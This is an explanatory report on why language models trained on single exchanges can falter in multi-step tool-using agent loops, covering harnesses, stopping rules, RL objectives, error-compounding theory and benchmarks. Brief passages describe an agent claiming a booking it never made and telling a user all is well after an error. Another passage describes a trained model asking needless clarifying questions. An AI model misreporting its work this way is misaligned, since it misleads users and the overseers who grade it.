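# Why language models trained and tested on single exchanges can fail in multi-step tool use

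## How a single exchange differs from a tool-using loop

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. For years developers mostly trained and graded such models on single exchanges, in which someone supplies a prompt, the model produces one response, and a person or program scores only that response. Researchers call this setting single-turn or one-shot.

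An agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. The model requests an action, such as a web search or a file edit, and the surrounding software carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until something ends it. Models that score well on single exchanges do not always perform well in the loop. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested a wide range of models in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* and found that the best ones excelled at single tool calls, but that memory, dynamic decisions and long tasks remained open problems. Possible causes of this gap include training on single exchanges, the greater length of the tasks, and faults in the tests or the surrounding software.

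The software that runs the loop can greatly affect how well a model performs. Lambert's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* describes a current language model as a combination of trained weights, tools (the actions the model can request) and a harness, the program that executes the requests, keeps the history and runs the loop. Lambert cites an NVIDIA experiment in which one model solved 3.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, in the Codex harness and 34.6% in another harness, Qwen Code. Reinforcement learning through the Codex harness then raised the 3.8% to 26.4%. Since the first two scores came from the same weights, a low score in a loop can reflect an unfamiliar harness as well as a weak model.

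### One request, step by step

Suppose a traveller asks an airline's agent to move booking K7Q2, Paris to Lisbon on Tuesday, to the earliest Wednesday flight with an available seat.

Before the model runs, the harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives. The context starts with a system prompt containing the airline's standing instructions, for instance that the agent may change bookings but not issue refunds. Tool descriptions follow, each giving the tool's name, purpose and arguments. For example, `search_flights` takes a route and a date, and `change_booking` takes a booking code and a flight. The traveller's message comes last.

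Given this input, the model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names `search_flights` and fills in Paris, Lisbon and Wednesday. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, the model "never runs anything on its own", so the harness runs the search and appends the call and its result to the context. The result lists two flights, at 07:10 and 09:40.

The model runs again, on the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the traveller's message, its own earlier call and the list of flights. It outputs a call to `change_booking` for the 07:10. The tool returns an error, because another customer has just taken the last seat, and the harness appends the error too. On its third run the model outputs a call for the 09:40, and the tool returns a confirmation. On the fourth run it outputs no tool call, only a message telling the traveller the new departure time. The harness delivers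 the message and the loop ends. The full record of messages, calls and results, from first to last, is called a trajectory.

Real agents work the same way at greater length. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's coding agent, in which each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the prompt grows with every call. An agent might make hundreds of calls in reply to one message. When the text approaches the limit of the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version, and later steps depend on how good that version is.

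From the second step on, part of the model's input exists only because of what the model did earlier. In a one-shot test, the person who writes the prompt fixes the whole input in advance. Nobody wrote the error message about the 07:10 flight beforehand, and the model would have avoided it by making a different first choice.

The closing message can also be false. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may report that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader that reads only the message cannot tell whether the reservation exists.

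### Two meanings of "multi-turn"

Researchers use "multi-turn" both for a conversation with several user messages and for a run with several tool calls after one user message. In this report, a turn is one user message and everything the model does in reply. A step is one model output within a turn, such as a tool call. The rebooking above took one turn and four steps.

The industry uses "turn" inconsistently. Bolin uses it in the sense just given, but the documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, counts every pass through the loop as a turn. In its example of a bug fix, the agent runs the tests, reads two files, edits one of them and tests again, then reports success. This counts as four turns, although the user has written only once. Research notation can also blur the difference. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian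 and colleagues, 2026) represents a conversation as a series of triples (user query, model response, tool output) in which the query or the output may be missing. A "five-turn" item could therefore be five user messages, or one message and a chain of calls.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the difference can matter. It tests an agent with tools that serves a customer played by a second language model. The customers have retail, airline or telecom problems, and the grade depends mainly on the final state of the system, for example whether the customer's mobile data works again. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer has tools too. Only the customer can switch off airplane mode on the phone, for instance, so the agent has to explain what to do. The researchers also ran these tasks without a customer, giving the agent a written ticket and control of every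 tool.

Success fell by 18 percentage points for gpt-4.1 and by 25 for o4-mini when the agent had to work through a customer. Both models date from spring 2025, so the size of the drop is out of date. The two settings also differ in more than the number of messages, since the agent without a customer gets a ticket that states the success criteria and can take every action itself. Even so, the comparison separates the difficulty of working through a customer from the difficulty of longer tasks, which a single "multi-turn" score would mix. Scores fell as tasks required more actions, with or without a customer.

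A study of chats in which users gradually reveal what they want is weak evidence about an agent that works alone for fifty steps, and a study of such an agent is no better as evidence about those chats.

### What the two kinds of training reward

After a model's initial training, developers adapt it mainly by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses, which can be answers to single prompts or whole trajectories. Lambert notes that when developers use trajectories, they do not train the model to reproduce the tool results, because it should learn to make tool calls, not to predict what a tool such as a flight database returns. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own outputs, a reward scores them, and training makes outputs with higher reward more likely.

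RL allows an exact statement of the difference between one exchange and a loop. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, set the two objectives beside each other. With slightly simplified notation, the single-turn objective is

$$J_{\text{single}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_0)}\big[\,r(a)\,\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights, and the policy $\pi_\theta$ is the set of probabilities that a model with those weights assigns to its possible outputs. The prompt is $s_0$, the response is $a$, and the response's score is $r(a)$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the responses the model would generate. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average score as high as possible, in practice over many prompts.

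The trajectory objective is

$$J_{\text{loop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $T$ is the number of steps in it and $t$ is the index of a step. The state $s_t$ is the condition of the whole environment at step $t$, $a_t$ is the model's output at that step, and $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for that output. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If $T$ is 1, the sum has a single term and the formula reduces to the single-turn objective. Zhang and colleagues call the single-turn case a degenerate decision process because the episode ends as soon as the model has responded.

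Between steps, the environment moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, which depends on the model's output and on events outside its control. The model receives only an observation $o_t=O(s_t)$, not the state itself. In the rebooking, the number of free seats on the 07:10 was part of the state, but the model had no information about it until the error arrived.

Many developers give an outcome reward, which scores only the end of the run. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) defines its training tasks this way, with one reward $r_T$ after the last step for completing the task. Every earlier term in the sum is then zero, and without discounting the objective becomes the average of $r_T$ alone. The traveller's agent would receive 1 if the database shows K7Q2 on the 09:40 flight and 0 otherwise. That reward does not indicate which of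 the four steps deserved the credit. The problem grows with the length of the run, and Lambert describes single rewards spread over trajectories of a hundred thousand to a million tokens. Zhang and colleagues' version of the objective also allows rewards for progress at individual steps, which eases this problem but requires someone to define progress.

In the single-turn objective, the model's weights affect only the response, but in the trajectory objective they also affect later contexts, because each output helps determine the next input. This is the main reason to expect that skill at single responses may not fully transfer to multi-step tool use.

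Training on multi-turn data can still optimise one response at a time rather than the whole trajectory. In the RL set-up that Liu and colleagues formalise, the model receives the beginning of a conversation from a dataset and generates several candidates for the next response. Each reward covers only one response, though the history may contain a dozen tool results. SFT on trajectories has a similar limit, because the model learns each step in contexts from runs it did not generate and never has to continue from its own mistakes. When an experiment compares "single-turn" with "multi-turn" training, it is worth checking whether the training optimised individual responses or whole trajectories.

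### How a loop ends

A single exchange ends after the harness runs the model once, but a loop needs a rule for when to stop. The simplest harness, which Lambert writes out in about a dozen lines of code, runs the model and looks for tool calls in the output. It executes any it finds, appends the results and runs the model again. Once the output contains no tool calls, the harness returns the text to the user.

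Other harnesses stop when the model calls a finishing tool or when its text contains an agreed phrase. Some determine whether to stop from structured data kept by the agent framework, the software package used to build the harness. Nearly any harness can also set a hard limit on the number of steps. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveys seventeen widely used agent frameworks and records where each gets its signal to continue or stop.

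| What normally ends the loop | Number | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| An output without a tool call | 6 | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangGraph's prebuilt agent, LangChain, Vercel AI SDK, Agno |
| A call to a finishing tool | 3 | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT classic |
| An agreed phrase in the model's text | 2 | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| A signal from the model, exact form undocumented | 2 | MetaGPT, Mastra |
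| A condition or limit that the framework computes | 3 | LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify, Semantic Kernel |
| Undocumented | 1 | CrewAI |

In thirteen of the seventeen frameworks, then, the loop normally ends because of something the model generates. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks for coverage rather than at random, and defaults change, so the count shows that the design is common but not its exact market share. Some entries are also simplified. LangGraph, for instance, lets developers replace the prebuilt rule with their own stopping conditions. A separate reading of the source code of five runtimes in deployed products, including Home Assistant and the coding agent OpenHands, found the same reliance on whether the model calls a tool.

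The no-tool-call rule is convenient but ambiguous. A text-only output may be a final answer, a plan that the model has described but not carried out, or, as Bolin points out, a question to the user. If the airline's agent had replied after the error that it would now try the 09:40, without making the call, the harness would have handed control back to the traveller with nothing rebooked. Ending the loop before the task is done is called premature termination. Such a run can go unnoticed in OpenHands. According to Wang and colleagues, it files a text reply without a tool call under the status "finished", which its code defines as having completed the task, even though it has a separate status for stuck runs.

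The opposite error is missed termination, in which the model keeps acting after the task is done or after further steps have stopped helping. A finishing tool does not prevent this, because the model still has to call it. Hard limits on the number of steps do contain it. Vercel's kit stops after 20 steps by default and Semantic Kernel's after 5, while OpenHands allows 500. But a limit only counts steps, so it can also stop the agent too early. According to Anthropic's documentation, a limit of two tool-using passes in the bug-fix example would have stopped the agent after it had read the files and before it edited anything. Whatever the limit, the model still has to stop at the right point, and how well models can report their own progress has to be tested by experiment.

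### What a one-shot grade leaves out

BFCL, the leaderboard of Patil and colleagues, includes single-turn categories that give the model a request and some function descriptions, then compare its call with a correct one by function name and arguments. According to Liu and colleagues, one set of these items is synthetic and another comes from real users. BFCL scores its multi-turn tasks separately. For the traveller's request, a single-turn item would check only the call to `search_flights`.

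A single-exchange test would not check the steps that depend on the list of flights, where the model has to find the earliest departure and copy its identifier correctly into the next call. A model could format every search perfectly and still ignore the results.

Single-exchange tests also don't measure how a model recovers from failure, because the tool never runs and so can't return an error. After the error about the 07:10, a sensible next step was to try the 09:40. Repeating the same call would have been useless, and telling the traveller that the change had gone through would have been worse. A model could make a perfect first call and then do any of the three.

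A single exchange can partly test restraint. Patil and colleagues include cases in which the model should not call any function, which test whether a first call is needless but not whether a fifth search adds anything to the previous four. Developers also have to test both cases where the model should use a tool and cases where it should not. Anthropic's tests for web search in its chat product included questions that require a search, such as the weather, and questions that do not, such as who founded Apple. The company warns that testing only the first kind can produce an agent that searches for almost everything.

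A tool-using loop also requires the model to stop at the right time. One-shot training teaches a model where to end a response, but not how to judge whether a task is finished, because a single exchange gives it no chance to get that wrong.

Tests of whole trajectories can also miss wasted steps. Anthropic advises graders to judge what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents find valid routes that test designers did not foresee. That advice is reasonable, but a grader that follows it strictly gives the same mark to an agent that rebooks the flight in four steps and one that takes forty. Anthropic's sample tests record the number of turns and tool calls alongside the grade, and one sets a maximum of ten turns.

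### From chat training to training on trajectories

According to Zhang and colleagues, early RL for language models mostly treated them as generators of single responses and tuned those responses to human preferences or benchmark scores. Tool use developed alongside this work. Lambert traces the current pattern to ReAct, a method from October 2022 that placed written reasoning and tool calls in one continuous stream of text. Toolformer, published the following year, trained a model to use tools. Its developers had the model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, executed them, and kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict. They then fine-tuned the model on the text with those calls. This selection still judged a call by its effect on the text right after it, not by whether it helped complete a task.

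Developers have since moved to SFT on full trajectories and RL inside environments, which are simulated or isolated computer systems where an agent can act and a program can check the result. Lambert gives three examples from 2026. OpenThoughts-Agent, an open project, assembled about 100,000 trajectories for fine-tuning. TMax generated about 14,600 terminal environments, with tasks ranging from single commands to workflows of 30 to 60 steps, and rewarded only the outcome. The developers of Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, created more than 51 million isolated environments during training, and a single run could include thousands of tool calls. K3 took more steps on average as the amount of RL increased.

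"Trained on single exchanges" no longer describes the strongest agents, though it fits many of the older and smaller models that researchers have studied. A failure in a 2024 chat model may have a different cause from the same failure in a 2026 agent that practised on thousands of long tasks. Trajectory training also has gaps. The Kimi team found that training with one fixed harness can make a model overfit to that harness, so they varied the harness during training. Lambert adds that agents in commercial products run inside complex harnesses that the training data may not contain.

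## What theory predicts when one-shot training meets a loop

There are three arguments that one-shot training leaves a model unprepared for a loop: small errors compound over many steps, training narrows the range of answers a model will try, and the loop produces inputs unlike any in the training data. The oldest argument, about compounding errors, comes from imitation learning, in which a program (the learner) trains on recordings of an expert at work.

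### Errors that compound

Recordings of a careful driver show the road only from the middle of the lane. If a model trained on them drifts towards the edge, it is in a situation its training never covered, so it is more likely to err again. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total error can grow with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) then showed when it grows only in proportion to the length.

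Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each of which costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (a complete failure). Let $J(\pi)$ be the learner's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's. If the learner disagrees with the expert at an average rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert reaches, then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+\varepsilon T^2$$

If $\varepsilon$ is instead the rate of disagreement in the situations that the learner itself reaches, then

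$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,\varepsilon T$$

Here $u$ is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If $\varepsilon=0.01$, $T=50$ and $u=1$, the first bound allows 25 extra failed steps and the second allows 0.5. It therefore matters whether the 1% error rate was measured in situations the expert reaches or in those the model reaches.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains informally why the number of failed steps can grow with the square of the run's length. The learner makes its first error at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and, if it cannot recover, fails every remaining step. With the 1% error rate and 50 steps used above, that comes to about 11 failed steps on average. The average reaches the full 25 only if all the errors fall on the first step. A 1% average over 50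 steps then means a 50% chance of an error on the first step, which makes the learner fail all 50.

To prove the linear bound, Ross and colleagues start with a run under the expert's control and hand it to the learner one step at a time. Each handover adds at most $u$ to the cost, and only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that step. Adding up the $T$ handovers gives a bound of $u\varepsilon T$.

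Training a learner on the situations it reaches itself can lower its error rate in them. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the method Ross and colleagues proposed, first trains the learner on the expert's runs and then lets the learner act. The expert labels every situation the learner reached with the right action, and the learner trains again on all the data so far. The cycle then repeats. If the airline's agent had put the traveller on the wrong flight, for example, DAgger would add a demonstration of how to continue from there.

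These bounds describe the worst case, so actual error may be lower, and the linear bound helps only where the agent can recover from mistakes. Ross and colleagues note that $u$ can be as large as order $T$, in which case the advantage disappears. An agent that picks the wrong flight can usually change it, so $u$ is small, but an agent that cancels a non-refundable ticket may be unable to undo the mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that access to the expert during training does not improve the worst-case guarantee.

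The theorems also concern learners that train on whole runs, so they are a criticism of SFT on trajectories more than of one-shot training. A model trained only on opening prompts has no known error rate at later steps, even in the teacher's situations, so we have no $\varepsilon$ to put into either formula.

More recent theory makes the compounding look less inevitable. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that if some setting of the model's weights could reproduce the expert's behaviour, standard next-token training approaches that behaviour as data accumulates, with a guarantee that does not worsen as sequences get longer. If no setting could, the trained model's error can exceed that of the best available model by a factor that grows with sequence length, and no objective that simply adds up a loss for each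 token avoids this. One of the paper's examples of this harder case is training a weak student to imitate a powerful teacher, as many agent experiments do. Results from small students may therefore overstate the problem for larger models.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, compared SFT with DAgger-style training on software repair. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to imitate a larger teacher, and measured how far the student's output probabilities were from the teacher's in contexts the student had reached itself. Under SFT on the teacher's trajectories, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. Under DAgger-style training, in which student and teacher took turns choosing steps and the teacher labelled every one, it stayed near 0.10. The student solved 22.9%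 of SWE-bench Verified after SFT and 27.3% after DAgger-style training. The improvement is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is far smaller than the fifty-fold difference between the two bounds.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, found a similar drift, with student and expert trajectories growing less alike as the runs went on. To address this, they let the student begin a task and had the expert take over at a random point within the first 30 steps. Models trained on the expert's part of these runs solved 13 to 14% more tasks, in relative terms, than models trained by ordinary imitation.

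Training on the model's own outputs can also go wrong over long runs. In on-policy distillation, the student generates a response and a teacher model supplies the probability it would have given each token. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that with several teachers, the combined target can favour a wrong beginning in long responses even when it ranks the complete responses correctly.

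### Independent errors and recovery

A simpler version of the compounding argument doesn't involve an expert. If each step has a 1% chance of failing and a task needs 100 correct steps, the chance of success is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces this argument to a 2023 post by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who applied it to tokens and concluded that language models were "doomed".

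Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at any other. Without that assumption, the same 1% rate is compatible with almost any success rate. For example, 99% of runs succeed if one run in a hundred goes wrong at every step and the others are flawless, but no runs succeed if each contains exactly one error at a random step.

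The calculation also treats a single error as fatal, but an agent can often repair the damage. Suppose each step breaks a working state with probability 1% and repairs a broken one with probability 90%. The chance that the state is broken at the end settles at $0.01/(0.01+0.90)$, about 1.1%, whether the run has 100 steps or 1,000. A tool's error message can also show an agent that something has gone wrong, which is help that a plain text generator doesn't get.

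*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found signs that early language models could recover from their own errors. Their output was somewhat worse when they had to continue from their own text, but the drop in quality did not grow as that text got longer. Those models had no tools, however, and a tool error such as deleting a file can be harder to recover from than a badly written sentence.

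Dependence between errors can also make matters worse. Mistakes stay in the context, where they can mislead later steps. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a simple model in which every earlier failure raises the chance of the next. If each step would fail with probability $\bar q$ in a clean context, then at step $t$

$$q_t\approx\bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

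where $c$ is the strength of the effect. With $\bar q=0.01$ and $c=0.02$, the failure rate rises from 1% at the first step to about 2.6% at the fiftieth. That value of $c$ is only an illustration, because the paper does not fit the formula to data. The size of the effect in real models has to come from benchmarks.

Arbuzov and colleagues object to the uniform error rate as well. They estimate that only 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and argue that the rest become easier to predict as text accumulates. With $k$ such key tokens among $n$, the chance of a correct output becomes

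$$P\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the error rates for the two kinds of token. If ten tokens out of 100 are key and have a 1% error rate, and the others are never wrong, the result is about 0.90 rather than 0.37.

This improvement comes from having fewer errors in total, though, not from concentrating them. If all of the original error fell on the ten key tokens, at 10% each, the chance of success would be $0.9^{10}$, about 0.35, slightly worse than before. The optimistic conclusion therefore depends on another of the paper's assumptions, that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. The paper supports this assumption with other researchers' results, but does not measure all the quantities together or show that the assumption holds for an agent's steps. A 200-step task may well contain twice as many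 critical decisions as a 100-step one.

### Repeating a wrong answer

The argument that RL encourages repetition is based on the single-turn objective, which is the average score over the model's possible responses. If one response scores highest, the model maximizes this average by giving that response every time. It gets no extra reward for being able to produce an alternative. Developers often add a term that preserves some variety, but the main pressure is towards fewer different answers.

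Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, connect this narrowing to repetition. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to a question. The collision probability is the chance that two independent answers are the same. Entropy, $H(q)=-\sum_y q(y)\log q(y)$, measures how spread out the probabilities are and is zero when the model always gives the same answer. One line relates the two:

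$$\text{Coll}(q)=\sum_y q(y)^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[q(y)]\ \ge\ \exp\!\big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log q(y)]\big)=\exp(-H(q))$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). The minimum chance of repetition therefore rises as entropy falls.

Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1. Two independent attempts agree with probability $0.81+0.01=0.82$. The entropy is about 0.325, so the bound is $\exp(-0.325)$, or about 0.72. For an even split between A and B, the probability of agreement and the bound are both 0.5.

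The proof assumes that each attempt comes from the same distribution, unaffected by the model's earlier answer or the reply to it. In a conversation or a loop, the model's input includes both. Its probabilities after "A is wrong, try again" can therefore differ greatly from its initial ones, and low entropy on the opening question doesn't limit the difference. Liu, Wang and colleagues state this assumption and justify it on the grounds that single-turn RL doesn't guarantee multi-turn ability. The lack of a guarantee doesn't show that the history has no effect, which only an experiment can test. In their experiment, small models repeated themselves more after single-turn RL.

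The same paper compares policies that sample every answer independently with policies that can use the history. Suppose B is the correct answer in the example above. Five independent attempts include B with probability $1-0.9^5$, about 41%. A policy that never repeats a rejected answer succeeds by the second attempt at the latest. In general, let $S_k(\pi)$ be the chance that policy $\pi$ finds a correct answer within $k$ attempts. Then

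$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{hist}}}S_k(\pi)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{ind}}}S_k(\pi)$$

Here $\Pi_{\text{hist}}$ contains the policies that may use the history, and $\Pi_{\text{ind}}$ contains those that sample every answer independently. A policy that may use the history can also ignore it, so $\Pi_{\text{hist}}$ contains $\Pi_{\text{ind}}$, and its best policy cannot be worse than the best in $\Pi_{\text{ind}}$.

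A policy at least as good therefore exists, but training may not find it. Using the history can even lower the success rate. In the example, a policy that always copies its first answer succeeds in 10% of cases, compared with 41% for independent attempts. This policy gets the same one-shot score as one that revises after every failure, because their first answers are equally good.

The worry is that the airline's agent would respond to the error about the 07:10 flight by requesting the same flight again. But repeating a call would be sensible if the booking system had failed to respond because of a network problem. The model has to use the error message to decide whether to repeat the call, and we cannot tell from a count of repeated calls whether it did.

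### Contexts that training never contains

The argument about missing coverage needs no assumption about how errors spread or whether attempts are independent. Li and colleagues write several training methods in a common form. Leaving out an optional penalty term, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_s,\;a\sim p_a}\big[w(s,a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is a context, $a$ is an output in that context, and $w$ is the output's weight. The distribution $p_s$ determines which contexts appear in training, and $p_a$ determines which outputs the model learns from.

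| Method | Source of the contexts | Source of the outputs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on trajectories | The teacher's runs | The teacher | The same for every output |
| RL | The model's own runs | The model | Higher for outputs that did better than expected |
| DAgger-style training | Runs in which teacher and model both take steps | The teacher | The same for every output |

In one-shot training, every context is an opening prompt. If none of these prompts contains a tool result, the training loss doesn't depend on the probabilities the model assigns after one. Two models could respond identically to every training prompt but differently to the error about the 07:10, with one trying the next flight and the other telling the traveller that all is well. Both would have the same training loss, so the loss gives no reason to prefer the model that tries the next flight.

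One-shot training also changes how a model behaves after tool results, because the model uses the same weights in every context. But nothing in the loss controls the direction of that change. The model's behaviour depends on how it generalises from its other training, and it may generalise very well. For example, an airline's error message resembles plenty of ordinary text, so a model might respond to it correctly without ever having seen one in a tool result. The coverage argument therefore proves that the loss doesn't directly constrain behaviour at later steps, but it doesn't prove that the behaviour will be bad.

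The theory clearly applies to when a model stops, because no one-shot example shows a half-finished task. A model could learn to finish after one response and so end its loop too early. If its training examples all consist of one function call, it could instead keep making calls and never finish. The theory gives no reason to expect one error over the other, so a prediction that one-shot training causes premature termination in particular needs additional evidence.

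Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model learns how a run normally ends more easily than it learns to judge whether the work is done. Before their training, the 4-billion-parameter model submitted a patch in 52.1% of software tasks. After SFT on trajectories that the teacher had completed, it submitted one in 97.6%. The model had already been through other training, so this is not a clean test of one-shot training, but the examples of complete runs plainly taught it to submit. Yet it solved only 22.9% of the tasks, so most of the submitted patches did not work.

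### Rewards for the next reply

Covering the later contexts is not enough if the reward ignores the consequences of each output. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about conversations. Common forms of RL from human feedback reward each reply for its immediate quality, so the total reward can be high even when the conversation fails. For example, a user who wants an engaging article might receive a good introduction and a good conclusion that do not fit together, when the model could have produced a better article by asking about tone.

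Their alternative scores a reply by the conversations it is likely to lead to. For a reply $m_j$, given the conversation so far $h_j$ and the user's goal $g$, the reward is

$$\text{MR}(m_j\mid h_j,g)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h_j,m_j,f\mid g)\big]$$

where $f$ is a possible continuation and $R^*$ is a score for the whole conversation. A second language model plays the user to generate the continuations. The score combines success at the task with a model's rating of the interaction, and it subtracts a penalty for length.

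In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code straight away but converts the text to lower case and removes common words, neither of which the user requested. Another reply first asks how to split the text, how to handle errors and whether the necessary package is installed. A reward for immediate helpfulness is higher for the code. A reward for correctness is zero for both replies, since the code is wrong and the other reply contains none. When the next two or three turns are included, the new reward is much higher for the reply with the questions, because the user's answers lead to a correct function.

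Wu and colleagues also compared the rewards by training a model with each one on document editing. The rewards that looked ahead produced better documents, shorter conversations and higher ratings for interactivity than three versions of an immediate reward. One of those versions had the same components as the new reward but no simulated future, which is good evidence that the look-ahead itself helped, though only for one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and mostly with simulated users. In a separate study with 201 people, the new training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

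On a set of questions with labelled ambiguities, the model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions after the training, up from 16%. But it also asked many more needless questions, answering only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%.

CollabLLM's reward is itself a score for one reply, so optimising one reply at a time is fine if the score accounts for the reply's later consequences. A human rater who understands that a clarifying question will save time can score it accordingly without any simulation. Problems arise when the score leaves out what happens after the reply. The experiments concern conversations with users, not tool calls, but the formula also applies to a step whose value appears later. If the airline's agent checked that a seat was still free before changing the booking, a grader that looked at that step alone might see only a delay.

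### Pretraining and imperfect trajectories

Every language model run in a tool-using loop has been trained on more than single exchanges. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge collection of text, includes long documents, interviews and forum threads. Many contain something like a loop, such as a programmer posting an error message, trying a suggestion, reporting the result and trying another. Rohatgi and colleagues note that next-token prediction is a special case of imitation learning. Pretraining is therefore already imitation over long sequences, including some in which people notice and correct mistakes.

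In an example from Liu, Wang and colleagues, a model that had not yet had any RL worked on a puzzle about letter values. It changed its guess when told it was wrong and identified more of the pattern as it went, but it never found the answer. One puzzle is weak evidence, but it raises the possibility that one-shot RL weakens an ability the model already has, rather than merely failing to teach a new one. If so, a small amount of multi-turn training might be enough to restore it.

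Training on trajectories is not always better, because the model can learn the mistakes in them. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) analyses imitation of an expert who sometimes errs. The guarantees need not worsen as tasks get longer if the expert is faultless, but with a noisy expert, the amount of recorded data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen once the noise rate exceeds roughly one divided by the number of steps, which is on the order of 2% for a 50-step task.

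Lauffer and colleagues ran into a form of this problem in practice. They kept only trajectories whose final patch passed all the tests, yet training on some of these severely damaged the model's performance. In the harmful runs, the student had repeatedly read the same files in small pieces before the task was solved, and these near-identical steps dominated the training. The researchers had to add a filter that removed any run with the same action three times in a row or at least twenty consecutive file reads.

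## Benchmark comparisons of the same models in one exchange and in many

The most direct way to measure the gap between single exchanges and longer interactions is to give a model the same task in both forms. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) did this with 15 models in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, and scores fell by 39% on average when a user revealed the instructions over several messages instead of one. Tool benchmarks also show large gaps, but they compare different tasks, and their scores depend on details of the test software.

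### One instruction, several messages

Laban and colleagues took about 600 instructions from existing single-turn benchmarks and split each into pieces called shards. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to build up 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the production rate, the target and the melting rate in separate messages.

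Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user. It chose which shard to reveal next, reworded it to fit the conversation and revealed at most one per message. The model under test was not told that more information would follow. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or no shards were left.

Splitting an instruction also changes its wording, which could lower scores for reasons unrelated to the conversation. To check this, the researchers also gave each model all the shards at once, as a bulleted list in one message. Scores on the lists averaged 95.1% of those on the original instructions, so the wording explains little of the drop. The results for GPT-4.1, one of the best models in the study, show the pattern on a scale from 0 to 100:

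| Task | Original instruction | All shards in one message | Shards over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Document summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The 39% is a relative drop. For each task, the researchers divided the score over several messages by the score on the original instruction, then averaged the results. They also summarise the finding as a fall from 90% to 65%, but no model in their table averages 90% over the six tasks, even with the original instructions, so 39% is the safer figure. The scoring favoured the longer conversations because a model could attempt an answer after every message and received credit for its best attempt, as Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain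 in the conference version of the paper.

Having more messages in a conversation doesn't by itself lower a model's score. In a control experiment, the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, and the model translated everything received so far. GPT-4o scored 40.9 this way and 35.9 with the whole document at once. Each new pair of sentences left the earlier translation intact, whereas in the other tasks a late piece of the instructions can change the whole answer. In those cases, splitting the instructions into just two pieces made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini much less reliable.

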